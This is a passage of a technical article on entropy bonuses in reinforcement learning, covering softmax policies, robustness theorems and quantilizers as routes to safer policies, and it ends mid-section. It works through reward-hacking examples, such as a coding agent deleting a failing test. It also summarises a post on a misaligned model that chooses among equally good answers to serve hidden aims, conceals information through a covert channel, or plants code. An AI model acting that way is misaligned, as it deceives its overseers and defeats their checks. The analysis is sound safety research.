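# Action-space entropy penalties in reinforcement learning and their limits as a route to safe policies

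## What an entropy bonus is and why it was hoped to make policies safer

An entropy bonus is a term that many reinforcement-learning methods add to the training objective to keep some randomness in how an agent chooses actions. Researchers introduced it because random choices help an agent explore. Some later hoped the same randomness would also make the trained agent safer, for at least three reasons. Each reason relies on a different mechanism, so one could be right even if the others are wrong.

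Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a *state* and takes an *action*, then receives a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state. Its *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each available action in each state. For a cleaning robot on a tiled floor, for example, the state could be the tile under it, and the four actions could move it one tile north, south, east or west. It could earn a reward of 1 on reaching its charging dock and 0 anywhere else. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes at the end, when a grader scores the whole answer.

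Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) notes that if the agent can see the full state, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in the same state. A fully trained agent may still choose at random among actions that tie for the highest value, but the ordinary objective gives it no extra reward for doing so.

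### Entropy, temperature and the objective

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy in state s the definition is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s),

with the sum running over the available actions. Suppose the robot has learned nothing yet and gives its four moves the probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Each move contributes −0.25 × ln 0.25 ≈ 0.347, and the entropy is 1.386 nats, which is ln 4, or exactly 2 bits if one takes logarithms to base two. No distribution over four options scores higher. Now suppose that training has brought the probabilities to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The favoured move contributes about 0.030 and each of the others about 0.046, for a total of 0.168 nats (0.24 bits), roughly an eighth of the maximum. Most of what is left comes from the three moves that the robot hardly ever makes. A policy that is certain of its move has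 an entropy of zero. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, an integral replaces the sum, and the value can then fall below zero.

The entropy bonus puts this quantity next to the reward. In the form that Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives in a review of the field, training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ].

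The weight α is the *temperature*. It sets the price of randomness in units of reward: at α = 0.1 the undecided robot collects 0.139 per step from the bonus and the nearly decided one 0.017, so the second needs to gain about 0.12 per step in reward to come out ahead. As α goes to zero the ordinary objective returns. Only the size of α relative to the reward matters, since dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying α by ten. Because a good value is hard to guess in advance, many implementations fix a target for the entropy and let α rise when the policy falls below it and sink when the policy exceeds it. (The "temperature" setting of a chatbot is a different thing. It rescales the probabilities when the model generates text, after training has ended.)

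Some authors call the entropy bonus an entropy penalty, which can confuse newcomers because the term penalizes low entropy. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021) subtracts a regularizer from the value of a policy and uses negative entropy as that regularizer. Subtracting negative entropy is the same as adding entropy, so "bonus" and "penalty" refer to the same term.

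### A bonus in the update, or in the value of the future

There are two ways to apply the bonus, and the objective above describes only one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, uses the other. PPO estimates from reward alone how much better each action turned out than expected. It then updates the policy to make the better actions more likely, adding the entropy at the visited states, times a coefficient, to the quantity this update maximizes. The bonus therefore encourages the policy to act more randomly in states the agent already visits, but gives the agent no incentive to seek out particular states.

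Soft Actor-Critic (SAC; Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) also counts entropy in the value of future states. Its value for a state is V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)], where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] is the value of taking action a and s′ is the state that follows. The average of −log π(a|s) is the entropy, so each state's value includes a bonus for the policy's entropy there and in all later states. Suppose the cleaning robot can enter either a corridor, where only one move makes sense, or an open hall, where all four moves are equally good. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the entropy of the first step in the hall raises the value of entering it by about 0.12 under SAC, while PPO's entropy bonus adds nothing to that value.

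*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls the first use an "entropy cost" and the second an "entropy reward", and gives a small example in which the difference determines whether the agent learns the task. An agent starts at the left end of a row of five nodes and loses 0.05 at every step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move it to the right. A uniformly random agent then has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.7, which adds roughly 0.14 per step at α = 0.2. Each step therefore gives a net reward of about 0.09, and because this reward stops when the episode ends, the agent does best by never reaching the right end. With the temperature fixed, SAC made hardly any progress in training, whereas a variant that kept entropy in the policy update but dropped it from the value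 of future states learned the task. The numbers are contrived, but the mechanism is general. An entropy bonus included in the value of future states is a second reward, and an agent can pursue it at the expense of the first.

The name *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* properly refers to methods of this kind, which count future entropy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds by whether entropy is intended as a heuristic or as a central principle. The distinction matters for safety claims because a theorem about the full objective does not automatically apply to a PPO run with an entropy coefficient.

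### Entropy as closeness to the uniform policy

Another description of the same bonus uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes the result. Let q be the uniform distribution u over n actions, so that u(a) = 1/n for each. Then

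D_KL(π‖u) = Σ_a π(a) log π(a) + log n = log n − H(π).

Raising entropy is the same as reducing the divergence from the uniform distribution, because log n does not depend on the policy. The robot with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.168 nats, so its divergence from uniform is 1.386 − 0.168 = 1.218 nats.

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) treats the entropy bonus as a special case of a penalty for departing from a chosen *reference policy*. When the reference policy is uniform, the penalty is equivalent to the usual entropy bonus, up to a constant. In both the general and the uniform case, the best policy weights actions exponentially by their value. An entropy bonus therefore draws the agent toward choosing uniformly at random among its actions, and whether that makes it safer depends on what those actions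 are. With a reference policy that imitates careful human behaviour, the same formula would draw the agent toward that behaviour instead.

The constant α log n is harmless at a single state but not always over an episode. If the agent can control how long the episode lasts, the constant adds up over the steps to a reward for prolonging it. In the five-node example, the bonus gave the random agent 0.14 per step. A penalty for divergence from the uniform distribution would instead give it 0 per step and remove the incentive to avoid ending the episode.

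### A tool for exploration

The idea goes back at least to Williams and Peng's *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (1991), which used variants of REINFORCE, an early learning rule, to look for the optima of several mathematical functions. One variant, which included a strategy of maximizing entropy, did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks. The problem there was search, since a learner that settles too soon on one region will miss a better one elsewhere.

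In 2008, Ziebart and co-workers used maximum entropy for a different purpose, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's recorded behaviour. Many rewards and policies can explain the same recordings. Among the distributions over behaviour that match the expert's statistics, the maximum-entropy principle selects the one that adds the fewest assumptions. In 2010, Ziebart extended the framework to sequential decisions, and later researchers took the maximum-entropy objective from that work.

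Deep reinforcement learning researchers then returned to using entropy for exploration. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reported that adding the policy's entropy to the objective discouraged agents from converging early on poor deterministic policies. Schulman, Wolski and co-workers added the term to PPO a year later for the same purpose, though they left it out of their comparison on simulated robots. Haarnoja and co-workers wanted entropy to help with both exploration and stable training that reuses old experience. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* found that in some environments a more random policy also smooths the optimization landscape and permits larger learning rates.

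Safety was not the purpose of any of this work. Zhan and co-workers mention in passing that promoting exploration and keeping the agent safe are separate reasons to regularize a policy. They suggest entropy for the first and, for the second, a barrier or an indicator function that rules out forbidden actions. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still presents the entropy bonus in PPO as something that can encourage exploration.

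The bonus has limits even for exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* tested six entropy coefficients with PPO, which learned to set a parameter of an evolutionary search algorithm. The bonus kept the policy from settling early on a poor choice, but at the higher coefficients learning fluctuated without converging, because randomness alone gave the agent too little guidance toward a better choice.

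### Where one can measure entropy

So far, this section has discussed the entropy of the policy's distribution over its next action. Entropy applies to any distribution, and Taricco's review organizes the literature by which distribution each method regularizes or measures. It covers actions, trajectories, occupancies, tokens and complete responses, as well as the random inputs and sampling paths of generative policies. The table adds a row for hidden states, which the review's taxonomy does not include.

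| Where | Distribution | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The policy's choice in one state | The next move is hard to predict |
| Trajectories | Whole sequences of states and actions | Complete runs differ from one another |
| States visited | The occupancy measure | The agent spreads its time over many situations |
| Tokens | A language model's next token | The next piece of text is hard to predict |
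| Whole answers | Complete responses to one prompt | Repeated attempts yield different responses |
| Hidden states | Activations inside the network | Internal representations vary widely |

Trajectory entropy mixes two sources of randomness, the agent's choices and the environment's chance events. Causal entropy, the version that Ziebart's line of work uses, counts only the choices. The *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

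d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

High action entropy does not guarantee a broad occupancy measure. Taricco notes that a policy can act randomly at every step and still remain in a small part of the state space, as the cleaning robot would if it wandered around a closet. Conversely, a purposeful policy can produce varied trajectories with little randomness at each step. A language model's actions are tokens, so its action-space entropy is token entropy, which may not reflect how much its whole answers vary.

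"Internal distribution" has no standard meaning in this literature. It could refer to the latent noise that a generative policy turns into an action, the activations of a network's hidden layers, or the spread of complete solutions that a model would produce if sampled many times. Here, *internal-distribution measure* means a measure of spread over a model's hidden activations, or over its implicit distribution of whole solutions, rather than over its next action. The two are not interchangeable. Varied activations can lead to the same answer, and no one can observe the full distribution over solutions directly.

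### Three hopes for safety

The oldest hope was that an entropy bonus would make policies robust to disturbance. Haarnoja and co-workers credited Ziebart with the observation that maximum-entropy policies withstand errors in the model of the environment. An agent that must succeed while acting somewhat randomly has to learn more than one way of succeeding, and some of those ways may still work when the environment changes. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. Ordinary training yields a single route, and a barrier placed across it after training stops the puck almost every time, whereas the maximum-entropy policy uses many routes and often gets around the barrier. They also note that this robustness was a conjecture before their own proof, which covers particular kinds of disturbance.

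A second hope is that the bonus weakens the optimization of a flawed reward. Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, and an agent that maximizes a faulty reward may exploit the fault, which is called *reward hacking*. With an entropy bonus, the agent loses the bonus if it puts all its probability on the top-scoring action. Suppose a sound answer scores 0.9 and an answer that exploits a bug in the grader scores 1.0. At α = 0.1, always exploiting the bug yields 1.0, while an even split between the two yields 0.95 in reward plus 0.069 in entropy, or 1.019, so the split is better. If the exploit scores 2.0 instead, always exploiting yields 2.0 and the even split only 1.519. In this example, the bonus protects against always exploiting the bug only when the exploit scores slightly more than the sound answer.

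Some theory supports this hope. Eysenbach and Levine show that the maximum-entropy objective protects against some misspecification of the reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of candidate rewards, there is a reward whose maximum-entropy policy is the best hedge against the whole collection. But the proof uses the logarithm of the hedging policy as that reward, so one has to find the policy before one can write down the reward.

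The remaining hope comes from AI safety research and concerns a reward's *free parameters*, the choices it leaves open. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a misaligned model that answers every query well but selects among equally good answers to serve an aim of its own. It might give sound advice each time a team asks which experiments to run first, yet consistently leave out what the team has overlooked. It might also use its choice of answers as a covert channel to hide information for later. A model that chose at random from all the equally good answers could do neither, because its choice would carry no information. In theory, a maximum-entropy optimum has this property because it gives equally valuable actions equal probability.

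*Unexploitable search* nevertheless raises two obstacles to using what it calls entropy penalties over the action space. The first is that the true optimum is probably computationally out of reach in most cases, so its good properties cannot by themselves support a claim of safety. The second is that, away from the optimum, a model can raise its token entropy in ways that don't affect safety, for instance by varying a program's variable names while leaving in place whatever it has planted in the code.

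## Theory: what the best entropy-regularized policy guarantees

Ideal training would find the policy that maximizes the sum of reward and entropy bonus. A simple formula for that policy gives the exact probability that it takes a harmful action. Researchers have also proved that it is robust to certain changes in the reward or environment. How much these results help with safety depends mostly on the reward assigned to the harmful action.

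### The softmax policy and the soft value

Take a single state with n actions, and let Q(a) be the value of taking action a, including whatever the agent can expect to collect afterwards. The best policy maximizes

F(π) = Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − α Σ_a π(a) log π(a),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. To find the maximum, attach a multiplier λ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

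Q(a) − α log π(a) − α − λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives exp(Q(a)/α) times a factor that is the same for every action. The constraint fixes the factor, so

π*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ_b exp(Q(b)/α).

This is the *softmax* policy. Taking logarithms shows that Q(a) − α log π*(a) equals α log Z for every action. The average of that quantity under π* is F(π*), so the best achievable total is

V = α log Σ_a exp(Q(a)/α).

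V is the *soft value* of the state. It is at least the highest Q(a) and exceeds it by at most α log n. The excess equals α log n when all n actions have the same Q(a).

In a task with many steps, the same calculation applies at every state, with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]. Q and V now depend on each other, but one can start from any guess for V and apply the two formulas in turn. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge on a single solution. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives this update for a family of regularizers that includes entropy.

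Substituting Q(a) = α log π*(a) + V into F gives, for any policy π,

F(π) = V − α D_KL(π‖π*).

The softmax policy is therefore the only optimum, and any other policy scores lower by α times its divergence from the softmax policy. This gap can be very small when the temperature α is low. With α = 0.1 and two equally good actions, the optimum chooses each action half the time, but a policy that chooses one of them 72% of the time scores only 0.01 lower. So a property that holds exactly at the optimum can fail noticeably in a policy that scores almost as well.

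### A harmful action and a sound one

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = exp( (Q(a) − Q(b)) / α ).

The policy's probability of choosing one action over another depends only on the difference in their values divided by the temperature. Suppose a coding agent can either repair a program or delete the test that the program fails, and that deleting the test is harmful. The table gives the probability of deletion for several differences in value.

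| Value of the harmful action relative to the sound one | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 5α higher | 100% | 99.3% |
| α higher | 100% | 73.1% |
| Equal | Any probability is optimal | 50% |
| α lower | 0% | 26.9% |
| 5α lower | 0% | 0.7% |
| 10α lower | 0% | 0.005% |

When the reward wrongly favours deleting the test over repairing the program by 5α, the bonus prevents deletion in 0.7% of cases, but it causes deletion just as often when the reward correctly favours repair by 5α. The two policies have the same entropy, 0.040 nats, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, regardless of which action each one belongs to. An agent that nearly always deletes the test therefore receives the same bonus as one that nearly always repairs the program.

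Whether the bonus reduces harm depends on how often the reward misranks the two actions and by how much. Suppose the reward misranks them in a fraction w of situations, and the gap between their rewards is always 5α. Without the bonus, the agent does harm at rate w. With it, the rate is w + 0.0067(1 − 2w), which is higher unless the reward is wrong more than half the time. If the gap is only α in the misranked situations and still 5α in the others, the bonus lowers the rate of harm once w exceeds about 2.4%. As in the earlier example of the bug in the grader, the bonus helps mainly when the reward favors the harmful action only slightly.

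Only the size of α relative to the reward matters, so dividing all rewards by ten shrinks a gap of 5α to 0.5α and changes the probabilities to 62% and 38%. Holding entropy at a target removes this dependence on scale, but the target then determines how often the agent takes the lower-scoring action. With two actions and a target of 0.040 nats, the agent takes the lower-scoring action 0.7% of the time, however bad that action is.

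In general, if the values of n actions span a range R, every action, good or bad, has a probability of at least exp(−R/α)/n. To push the harmful action in the two-action case below one in a million, its reward must be at least 13.8α lower than the sound action's. Even small probabilities matter in a long output, where there are many chances to go wrong. The probability reaches zero only if the penalty is infinite or a rule removes the action from the list.

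Other regularizers have no such floor. Brekelmans and colleagues analyze one based on Tsallis entropy, a variant that can assign poor actions a probability of exactly zero. For the order-2 version, in their scaling, the better of two actions has probability 1/2 + Δ/(4α), where Δ is the gap in value, until this reaches 1 at a gap of 2α. The agent then never deletes the test when deletion scores 5α lower, but it always deletes the test when a wrong reward scores deletion 5α higher, so it loses the small protection that the floor gave.

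### The theorem about changed rewards

The formula assumes that the agent faces the reward it trained on. Eysenbach and Levine ask how the same policy would perform under other rewards. They prove that if the reward is finite and the policy gives every action a positive probability, the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's lowest expected reward over a certain set of altered rewards. Maximizing the objective therefore maximizes expected reward in the worst case within that set.

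The single-state case shows why. Let the altered reward be r(a) + u(a), and admit every change u that satisfies

Σ_a exp(−u(a)/α) ≤ 1.

The admissible change that hurts a given policy π most is u(a) = −α log π(a), which makes the sum exactly 1. Its average under π is α H(π), so the worst-case expected reward equals the original expected reward plus the entropy bonus.

With a finite list of actions, however, no term of that sum can exceed 1, so no u(a) can be negative. The set therefore contains only rewards at least as high as the original for every action. It excludes the original itself, since u = 0 makes the sum equal to n. Eysenbach and Levine themselves state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues object that this sort of guarantee is of little use, because one wants to know how the policy performs when some rewards turn out lower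 than expected.

They fix the problem by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for divergence from the uniform distribution, which differs from it by the constant α log n. Write δ(a) for the amount by which the training reward r overrates action a compared with another reward r′. The condition for membership becomes

(1/n) Σ_a exp(δ(a)/α) ≤ 1,

and every r′ that meets it satisfies

E_π[r′] ≥ E_π[r] − α D_KL(π‖u),

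where u now stands for the uniform distribution. The original reward belongs to this set, and so do rewards that are lower for some actions, provided they are sufficiently higher for others. In a small grid world where a pill pays 5 and stepping into water costs 1, Brekelmans and colleagues computed the worst case at each square. Next to the pill, it lowered the reward for moving onto the pill and raised the reward for moving toward the water.

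The two formulations led to a disagreement about the effect of the temperature α. In their appendix, Eysenbach and Levine found that raising α shrinks the set of rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues found that it enlarges the set, and they attribute the earlier result to the missing constant. Both calculations are correct, but the entropy version guarantees α log n more reward over a smaller set, so comparing only the sizes of the sets is misleading. As α grows without limit, the version with the constant covers every reward whose average over the actions is at least that of the original. In that limit the policy is uniform, so its expected reward is that average and the guarantee is trivial.

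*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) generalizes the argument to any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure, including imitation of an expert. It considers an imaginary opponent who changes the reward to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty for departing from the original. For the regularizer in Soft Actor-Critic, the penalty at a state is α times the average of exp(δ(a)/α) − 1 over the actions, where δ(a) is the reduction in the reward for action a. The opponent's penalty is the largest of these values across all states. With two actions, lowering one reward by 5α and leaving the other unchanged incurs a penalty of 73.7α but reduces the agent's reward by at most 5α, so the opponent would not make this change.

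Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is optimal in the ordinary sense for the reward the opponent chooses. For entropy regularization, this doesn't show that the policy is good, because every policy is optimal for that reward. The worst-case reward takes the form V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], and the discounted sum of such terms equals V at the starting state whatever the agent does. Brekelmans and colleagues show the same thing from the agent's side, where the altered values of all actions are equal at the optimum. The useful part of the theory is the lower bound on reward, though how useful it is depends on which rewards the set contains.

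### Whether real reward errors fall inside the set

A common misspecification is a reward that is accurate except that it overrates an exploit. The exploit's δ is positive and every other δ is zero, so the average of exp(δ/α) is greater than 1. Such an error lies outside the set, however small it is and whatever the temperature. The theorem covers an overrated action only when the training reward also underrates other actions. With two actions, overrating one by 0.5α requires underrating the other by at least 1.05α. With n actions, one can be overrated by at most α log n, and coming close to that limit requires underrating every other action by a very large amount.

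One can still get something from the theorem by accepting a lower bound on reward. For any pattern of errors, adding the constant

c = α log( (1/n) Σ_a exp(δ(a)/α) )

to the true reward brings it into the set, so the policy's true expected reward is at least the promised amount minus c. In the coding example, suppose deletion is really worth the same as repair, and the grader overrates it by 5α. Measuring from the value of repair, the original bound promises 4.31α, but c is also 4.31α. The corrected bound is zero, which is exactly what the agent receives.

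The correction is smaller when there are many sound alternatives. If one of 1,001 actions is an exploit overrated by 5α, then c = 0.14α, because averaging over the actions dilutes its effect. This is the theorem's best case for safety, though it depends on how one counts actions. Dilution does not help against severe harm. When δ is much greater than α log n, as when the reward fails to register a catastrophe, c is approximately δ − α log n, and each further unit of unrecognized harm lowers the bound by about one unit.

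Raising the temperature until α log n covers the largest plausible error makes the policy take worse actions more often, even when the reward is correct. If the error can be as large as the whole range of values R, then α must be at least R/log n, and the softmax policy chooses its best action at most n times as often as its worst. With two actions, it takes the worse one at least a third of the time.

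Designers who can say what might be wrong with a reward can target the protection better. Eysenbach and Levine's method starts from a list of candidate rewards, looks for a single reward r* that satisfies Σ_a exp(r*(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1 at α = 1 for every candidate r′, and then trains with entropy on r*. They tested it on ten one-step problems, each with five actions and five randomly drawn candidate rewards. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable worst-case reward, the method averaged 0.91, compared with 0.60 for choosing uniformly at random and 0.56 for optimizing the lowest candidate reward of each action. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) likewise shows how to derive the matching regularizer from a set of uncertain rewards. Both approaches require someone to anticipate the error, so they will usually leave out an exploit that no one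 has thought of.

### The theorem about changed environments

The main theorem of Eysenbach and Levine concerns disturbances to the *dynamics*, the probabilities p(s′|s,a) with which each action leads to each next state. It requires a reward that is always positive and dynamics with finite entropy. The policy must also train on a different reward from the one it is meant to maximize robustly. For episodes of T steps this pessimistic reward is

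r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H[s′ | s, a],

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily, and the entropy term favours states where the outcome is already uncertain, which leaves an opponent less to exploit. The theorem then gives a lower bound on performance under any altered dynamics p̃ in a certain set:

min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T exp( J(π; p, r̄) ),

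with J the maximum-entropy objective at α = 1. A corollary covers plain expected reward when both the dynamics and the reward change.

The proof first rewrites a change in the dynamics as a change in the reward. If a transition becomes less likely, the proof treats its reward as lower by log p − log p̃. This step applies Jensen's inequality twice, and each use can loosen the bound. The rest of the proof follows the argument for changed rewards, where the policy's entropy again accounts for the worst case.

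The set contains every p̃ that stays within a budget ε. The ratio p/p̃ is summed or integrated over actions and next states, and the logarithm of the result, added up along an episode and averaged over the policy's behaviour, may not exceed ε. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a larger budget. The opponent can use this budget for a large disturbance in a few states or small ones in many.

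In one of their worked examples, a number on a line moves at each step according to the agent's action plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The opponent shifts the next position by β and raises the standard deviation to √2, which uses β²/2 + 5.65 of its budget per step. A budget of 10 per step allows a shift of almost 3, and a budget below 5.65 allows none. They also note that leaving the amount of noise unchanged would require an infinite budget. The set therefore excludes any shift that doesn't change the noise, and even the undisturbed environment. A solid barrier is excluded for a similar reason, because making a previously possible transition impossible sends p/p̃ to infinity. The barrier in their puck demonstration therefore illustrates the idea behind the theorem but is not an instance of it.

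Most engineers train on the reward they care about and never compute the pessimistic reward r̄. Eysenbach and Levine point out that the theorem still covers the resulting policies, but for a different reward. If the noise is the same everywhere, its entropy is constant, and inverting the formula shows that a policy trained on r has its guarantee for a reward proportional to exp(T r). In an episode of 100 steps, an action whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's under r has a reward about 22,000 times as large under exp(T r). We can therefore infer little about performance on the original task from a lower bound on that quantity. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the pessimistic reward is hard to estimate in general, and that they do not know how their set relates to the sets that control theorists normally use.

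### Quantilizers: a cap on every action

Jessica Taylor proposed another way to weaken optimization, the *quantilizer*, in a paper announced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*New paper*, 2015). Her abstract gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* b over actions, ideally one that describes behaviour people already consider acceptable. *When to Use Quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. If q is 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of the actions, weighted by b, keeping their relative probabilities under b.

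The cost bound follows in two steps. An action in the top fraction has probability b(a)/q, and any other action has probability zero. Ties at the threshold do not change this much: in the definition that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses, tied actions share the remaining probability in proportion to b. So for every action

p(a) ≤ b(a)/q.

Multiplying by any cost c(a) that is never negative and summing over the actions gives

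E_p[c] ≤ (1/q) E_b[c].

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected loss at most ten times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if the utility function ignores the loss or ranks the most harmful actions highest. Suppose the base distribution causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and no loss otherwise, so its expected loss is 1. A 0.1-quantilizer then has an expected loss of at most 10, while a maximizer whose utility function ranks the disastrous action highest has a loss of 1,000.

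The quantilizer also has the highest expected utility of any policy with the same worst-case guarantee. If designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most C under the base, the worst-case expected cost of a policy p is C times the largest value of p(a)/b(a). The quantilizer keeps this ratio at or below 1/q. It maximizes expected utility under that cap by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, then moving down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1.

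Entropy places no such limit on individual actions. With a million actions to choose from, a policy can give half its probability to one disastrous action, spread the rest evenly, and still have an entropy of 7.6 nats, the same as a uniform choice among 2,000 actions. A quantilizer with a uniform base and the same entropy would give each action a probability of at most 0.05%. Both policies meet the same entropy target, but the first takes the disastrous action at least a thousand times as often as the quantilizer would.

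A softmax policy lacks the quantilizer's guarantee even when both use the same trusted base policy. Suppose the base is the behavior of careful people, who would take a harmful action 0.1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer takes that action at most 1% of the time, whatever its score. A softmax policy with the same base takes it 12.9% of the time if it scores 5α above the alternatives, and 95.7% of the time if it scores 10α above them. As that margin grows, the softmax probability approaches 100% for any action to which the base gives nonzero probability.

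Repeated decisions weaken the quantilizer's bound. If the agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, the probability of a complete sequence can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)^T, which is ten billion for q = 0.1 and ten steps. The bound on expected harm keeps its factor of 1/q if each step's harm depends only on that step's action and the harms add up, but a plan that does harm only when all its parts are in place violates that condition. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequential tasks under a similar assumption of independent harms and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so computation is a smaller obstacle than the assumption.

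*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic question of where a trusted base distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected cost. It also cautions that stricter selection seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer that builds another agent has no particular reason to make it a quantilizer too.

An entropy bonus pulls a policy toward the uniform distribution, which is an especially poor base for a quantilizer. In the coding example, the uniform distribution assigns 50% to deletion. The strictest useful setting, q = 0.5, always selects the higher-scoring action, so the quantilizer always deletes the test if deletion scores higher. The problem is worse for longer actions, such as whole programs. Suppose that one in a million random programs solves a task, and that one in a million does serious damage while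 scoring well. To produce mostly working programs, a quantilizer with a uniform base would need a q of about one in a million. The bound on the probability of damage would then be about 1, which guarantees nothing. If programs by careful engineers work half the time and do serious damage once in a million, a quantilizer based on them can use q = 0.1 and keep the probability of damage to at most one in 100,000.

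## Theory: why action entropy counts ways of acting and not outcomes

When an agent chooses uniformly among actions, the probability of each outcome depends on how someone has divided its behaviour into actions. If the coding agent has one command for repairing the program and one for deleting the failing test, it deletes the test half the time. If it has nine deletion commands that all do the same thing, it deletes the test nine times in ten. The entropy bonus treats every command as a separate option, even when several have the same effect.

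### The two parts of action entropy

Let A be the action and O the outcome, and suppose that each action leads to exactly one outcome. The entropy of the pair expands in two ways:

H(A, O) = H(A) + H(O|A) = H(O) + H(A|O).

H(O|A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows the action. Here it is zero, so

H(A) = H(O) + H(A|O).

The first term is the outcome entropy. The second is the average entropy of the choice among actions that share an outcome, and the bonus weights both equally. An agent that always deletes the test, but picks evenly among the nine deletion commands, has an action entropy of ln 9, or 2.20 nats, and an outcome entropy of zero. An agent that deletes or repairs with equal probability, using one fixed command for each, has an action entropy of 0.69 nats. The first agent receives more than three times the bonus of the second, although its outcome is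 fully predictable.

H(A|O) is never negative, so action entropy is an upper limit on outcome entropy. When action entropy is low, the outcome can hardly vary, but when it is high, the outcome may vary a lot or not at all. If chance also affects the outcome, the mutual information between A and O replaces H(O) in the formula. It measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and H(A|O) can still account for all of the action entropy.

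### What n equivalent actions are worth

Suppose n_o actions lead to outcome o, each with the same value Q(o), and let p(o) be the total probability that the policy gives them. For any fixed p(o), entropy is highest when the policy divides that probability evenly among the n_o actions, which makes the entropy within the group log n_o. The objective then becomes

F = Σ_o p(o) [ Q(o) + α log n_o ] + α H(O).

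This is an entropy-regularized choice among outcomes in which each outcome has gained an extra reward of α log n_o. The best policy chooses outcomes with probability

p*(o) ∝ n_o exp(Q(o)/α).

If nine actions lead to a harmful outcome, one leads to a safe outcome, and all ten earn the same reward, ordinary reinforcement learning ranks them equally. At any temperature above zero, the maximum-entropy policy gives each action a probability of 10%, so it causes harm 90% of the time. Its action entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten actions, but 1.98 of those nats come from the choice among harmful actions. The outcome entropy is 0.33 nats, less than half of what an even split between harm and safety would give.

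To reduce the probability of harm to 50%, the safe outcome's reward must exceed the harmful outcome's by α ln 9, about 2.2α. Reducing it to 1% requires a margin of 6.8α, compared with 4.6α if there were only one harmful action. Duplicate actions are also easy to create. Adding an option with a thousand settings and no effect to a harmful command raises the command's total probability as much as adding 6.9α to its reward would.

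The same arithmetic can favour safety. With nine safe actions and one harmful one, the policy does harm only 10% of the time. But the number of actions of each kind depends on the interface, and a designer who adds a second way of doing something for convenience changes it unintentionally. Duplicate actions also weaken the robustness theorem's best case, in which a thousand sound actions diluted a single exploit. If the exploit also has a thousand variants, the reduction in guaranteed reward rises from 0.14α to 4.31α.

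### Redundant actions in games and simulated control

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose rewarding the entropy of the next state in place of the entropy of the action. In a deterministic environment this replaces the usual bonus for an action, −log π(a|s), with

−log( π(a|s) + η(s,a) ),

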